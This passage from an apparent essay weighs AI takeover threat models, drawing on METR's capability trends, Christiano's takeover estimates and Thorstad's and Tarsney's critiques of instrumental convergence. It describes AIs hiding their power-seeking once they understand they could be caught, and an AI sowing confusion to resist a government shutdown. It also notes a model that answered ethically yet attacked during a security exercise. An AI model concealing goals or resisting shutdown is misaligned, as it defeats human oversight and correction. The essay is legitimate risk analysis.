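Threat models that need little awareness are most likely to come true if there is a long period in which AIs can do great harm but understand only their surroundings. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported evidence of very fast progress. The length of the longest tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes, has been doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software.

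If the narrow period lasted four such doublings, it would end in a little over 14 months, or in four years at one doubling a year. Four is arbitrary, and success at long software tasks isn't the same as understanding politics. But current models could change quickly, since they mostly need to start using facts they already have.

Carlsmith gives another reason to expect only a short period in which people see widespread, open attempts to seek power. To see why money and computers would be useful, an AI needs much the same understanding of its situation as it needs to see what happens if it gets caught. AIs might therefore begin to hide their power-seeking soon after they begin it. He suggests that the period could be very short or might never come, even if AI generally improves gradually.

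Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on institutions in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will determine when its effects arrive. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Dealing with governments is very open-ended, so AI could remain much better at programming than at politics, which would prolong the narrow period. A cautious ministry might also prolong it by confining its AI to a narrow job, with few permissions and little information about anything else.

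A longer narrow period doesn't necessarily make gradual disempowerment more likely soon. Slow adoption delays the dependence on AI that these threat models require, and gives people more time to notice problems. That time may not help much, since institutions that are slow to adopt AI may be just as slow to correct its mistakes. Slow institutional change is therefore a better reason to worry about gradual threat models over decades than over the next two years.

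Fast progress, by contrast, leaves less time for dependence to build up and brings forward the AIs that could plan a takeover. Threat models that need little awareness would be most likely if AIs were deployed rapidly but stayed narrow. Neither METR's results nor the argument by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan gives much reason to expect that combination.

### Christiano's estimate for the coming year

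Paul Christiano, who described both gradual failures in *What failure looks like*, now sees a serious risk of takeover within a year. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published on 16 November, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this risk looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought it would be well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that significantly slowed them. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his three-year estimate as nearly 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps.

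By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", as people do today. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a lecture in which he said that even Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. AIs could in principle reach that position gradually, but his 10% estimate for takeover within a year depends heavily on superintelligence, which he gives about a one-in-three chance of arriving in that time if development doesn't slow down. If all of the 10% came from superintelligence, and slowing down didn't make its arrival more likely, his estimates would imply that a superintelligence, if it arrived, had at least a 30% chance of taking over.

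*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports an expert's warning that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, the AI could leave the public unsure whether the culprit was the AI, the government or a technology company. An AI would need global awareness to do this, and couldn't if it understood only its own data centre. But Christiano told Patel that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could end up with abilities that gave people very little chance of competing with it.

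Weak correction matters in his account too, so it isn't specific to the gradual threat models. He worries that companies couldn't safely pause during rapid progress, because someone might steal their models or methods and race ahead. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He thought better security would take months, possibly six to twelve.

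This is one researcher's judgement, and he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he had recently joined. If he is roughly right about the speed of progress, a threat model that needs years of growing dependence can hardly be the most likely way to lose control in the next twelve months. If superintelligence is decades away, the gradual models become more likely because dependence has much more time to grow.

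### If AIs don't seek power by default

Planned takeovers depend on AIs wanting power, and the usual reason to expect that is instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that getting from instrumental convergence to catastrophe takes much more than its defenders have shown. Power may help an AI achieve many goals, but that doesn't mean the AI will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even if many AIs would pursue some power, a catastrophe would require them to pursue so much that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded.

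A misaligned AI wouldn't necessarily try to take over. One that slightly overvalued green tea, for example, wouldn't need to conquer anyone. Thorstad also doubts that capable AIs would follow careless instructions to disastrous extremes. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

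That answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because Claude Mythos 5 also gave the right answers about harming a stranger and attacked anyway. But attacking during a security exercise is much less extreme than seeking to rule the world, and Thorstad reasonably demands an argument connecting the two.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to the mathematical results about keeping options open. In Alexander Turner and colleagues' 2021 model, switching off leads to a single state that the agent can never leave. If we shuffle the rewards among all the possible states, most arrangements therefore favour staying on. Thorstad proposes replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can move about but do only trivial things, such as counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most arrangements now favour entering Dreamland. If real agents would go there, developers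 have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would instead see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, then the number of available states is not a good guide to their behaviour.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) finds more truth in instrumental convergence. In his model, an agent moves through a series of choices and chance events towards a final outcome. A position gives the agent more power if the agent can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes from there. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer the first.

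Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might choose between a veto, which lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely, and a boost, which lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

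| What the agent wants | Chance of success with the veto | Chance of success with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome | 100% | 83% |
| To get one good outcome | 33% | 50% |

Neither option is simply more powerful than the other. An agent that could bring about any outcome would not face this problem, because it could choose the one it liked best. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about AIs with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, and much less informative about AIs in a world of many comparable powers, where seeking more is risky and means giving up other things. He doesn't argue that real AIs will have anything like random goals, and he leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. Gaining power doesn't always require this. For example, if each person in a group of friends would happily accept any pizza another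 suggested, they all have complete power over the order.

This is a problem for the claim that AIs with less awareness are the greater danger. Instrumental convergence predicts most about AIs that are close to overwhelming power. An AI that runs a shop or advises a ministry is far from having such power, so the usefulness of power alone doesn't show that it will keep seeking more. Christiano's influence-seekers have some independent support, because training might reward influence directly, but his argument also relies partly on influence being useful for many goals.

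Neither philosopher's argument applies to threat models that don't require an AI to seek power, such as gradual disempowerment or a human coup carried out with obedient AI. If Thorstad is right, these threat models make up a larger share of the remaining risk, though they are no more likely than before. If his critique halved the invented probability of a planned takeover from 0.06 to 0.03, a gradual route that didn't depend on AIs seeking power would stay at 0.0475 and become the more likely of the two.
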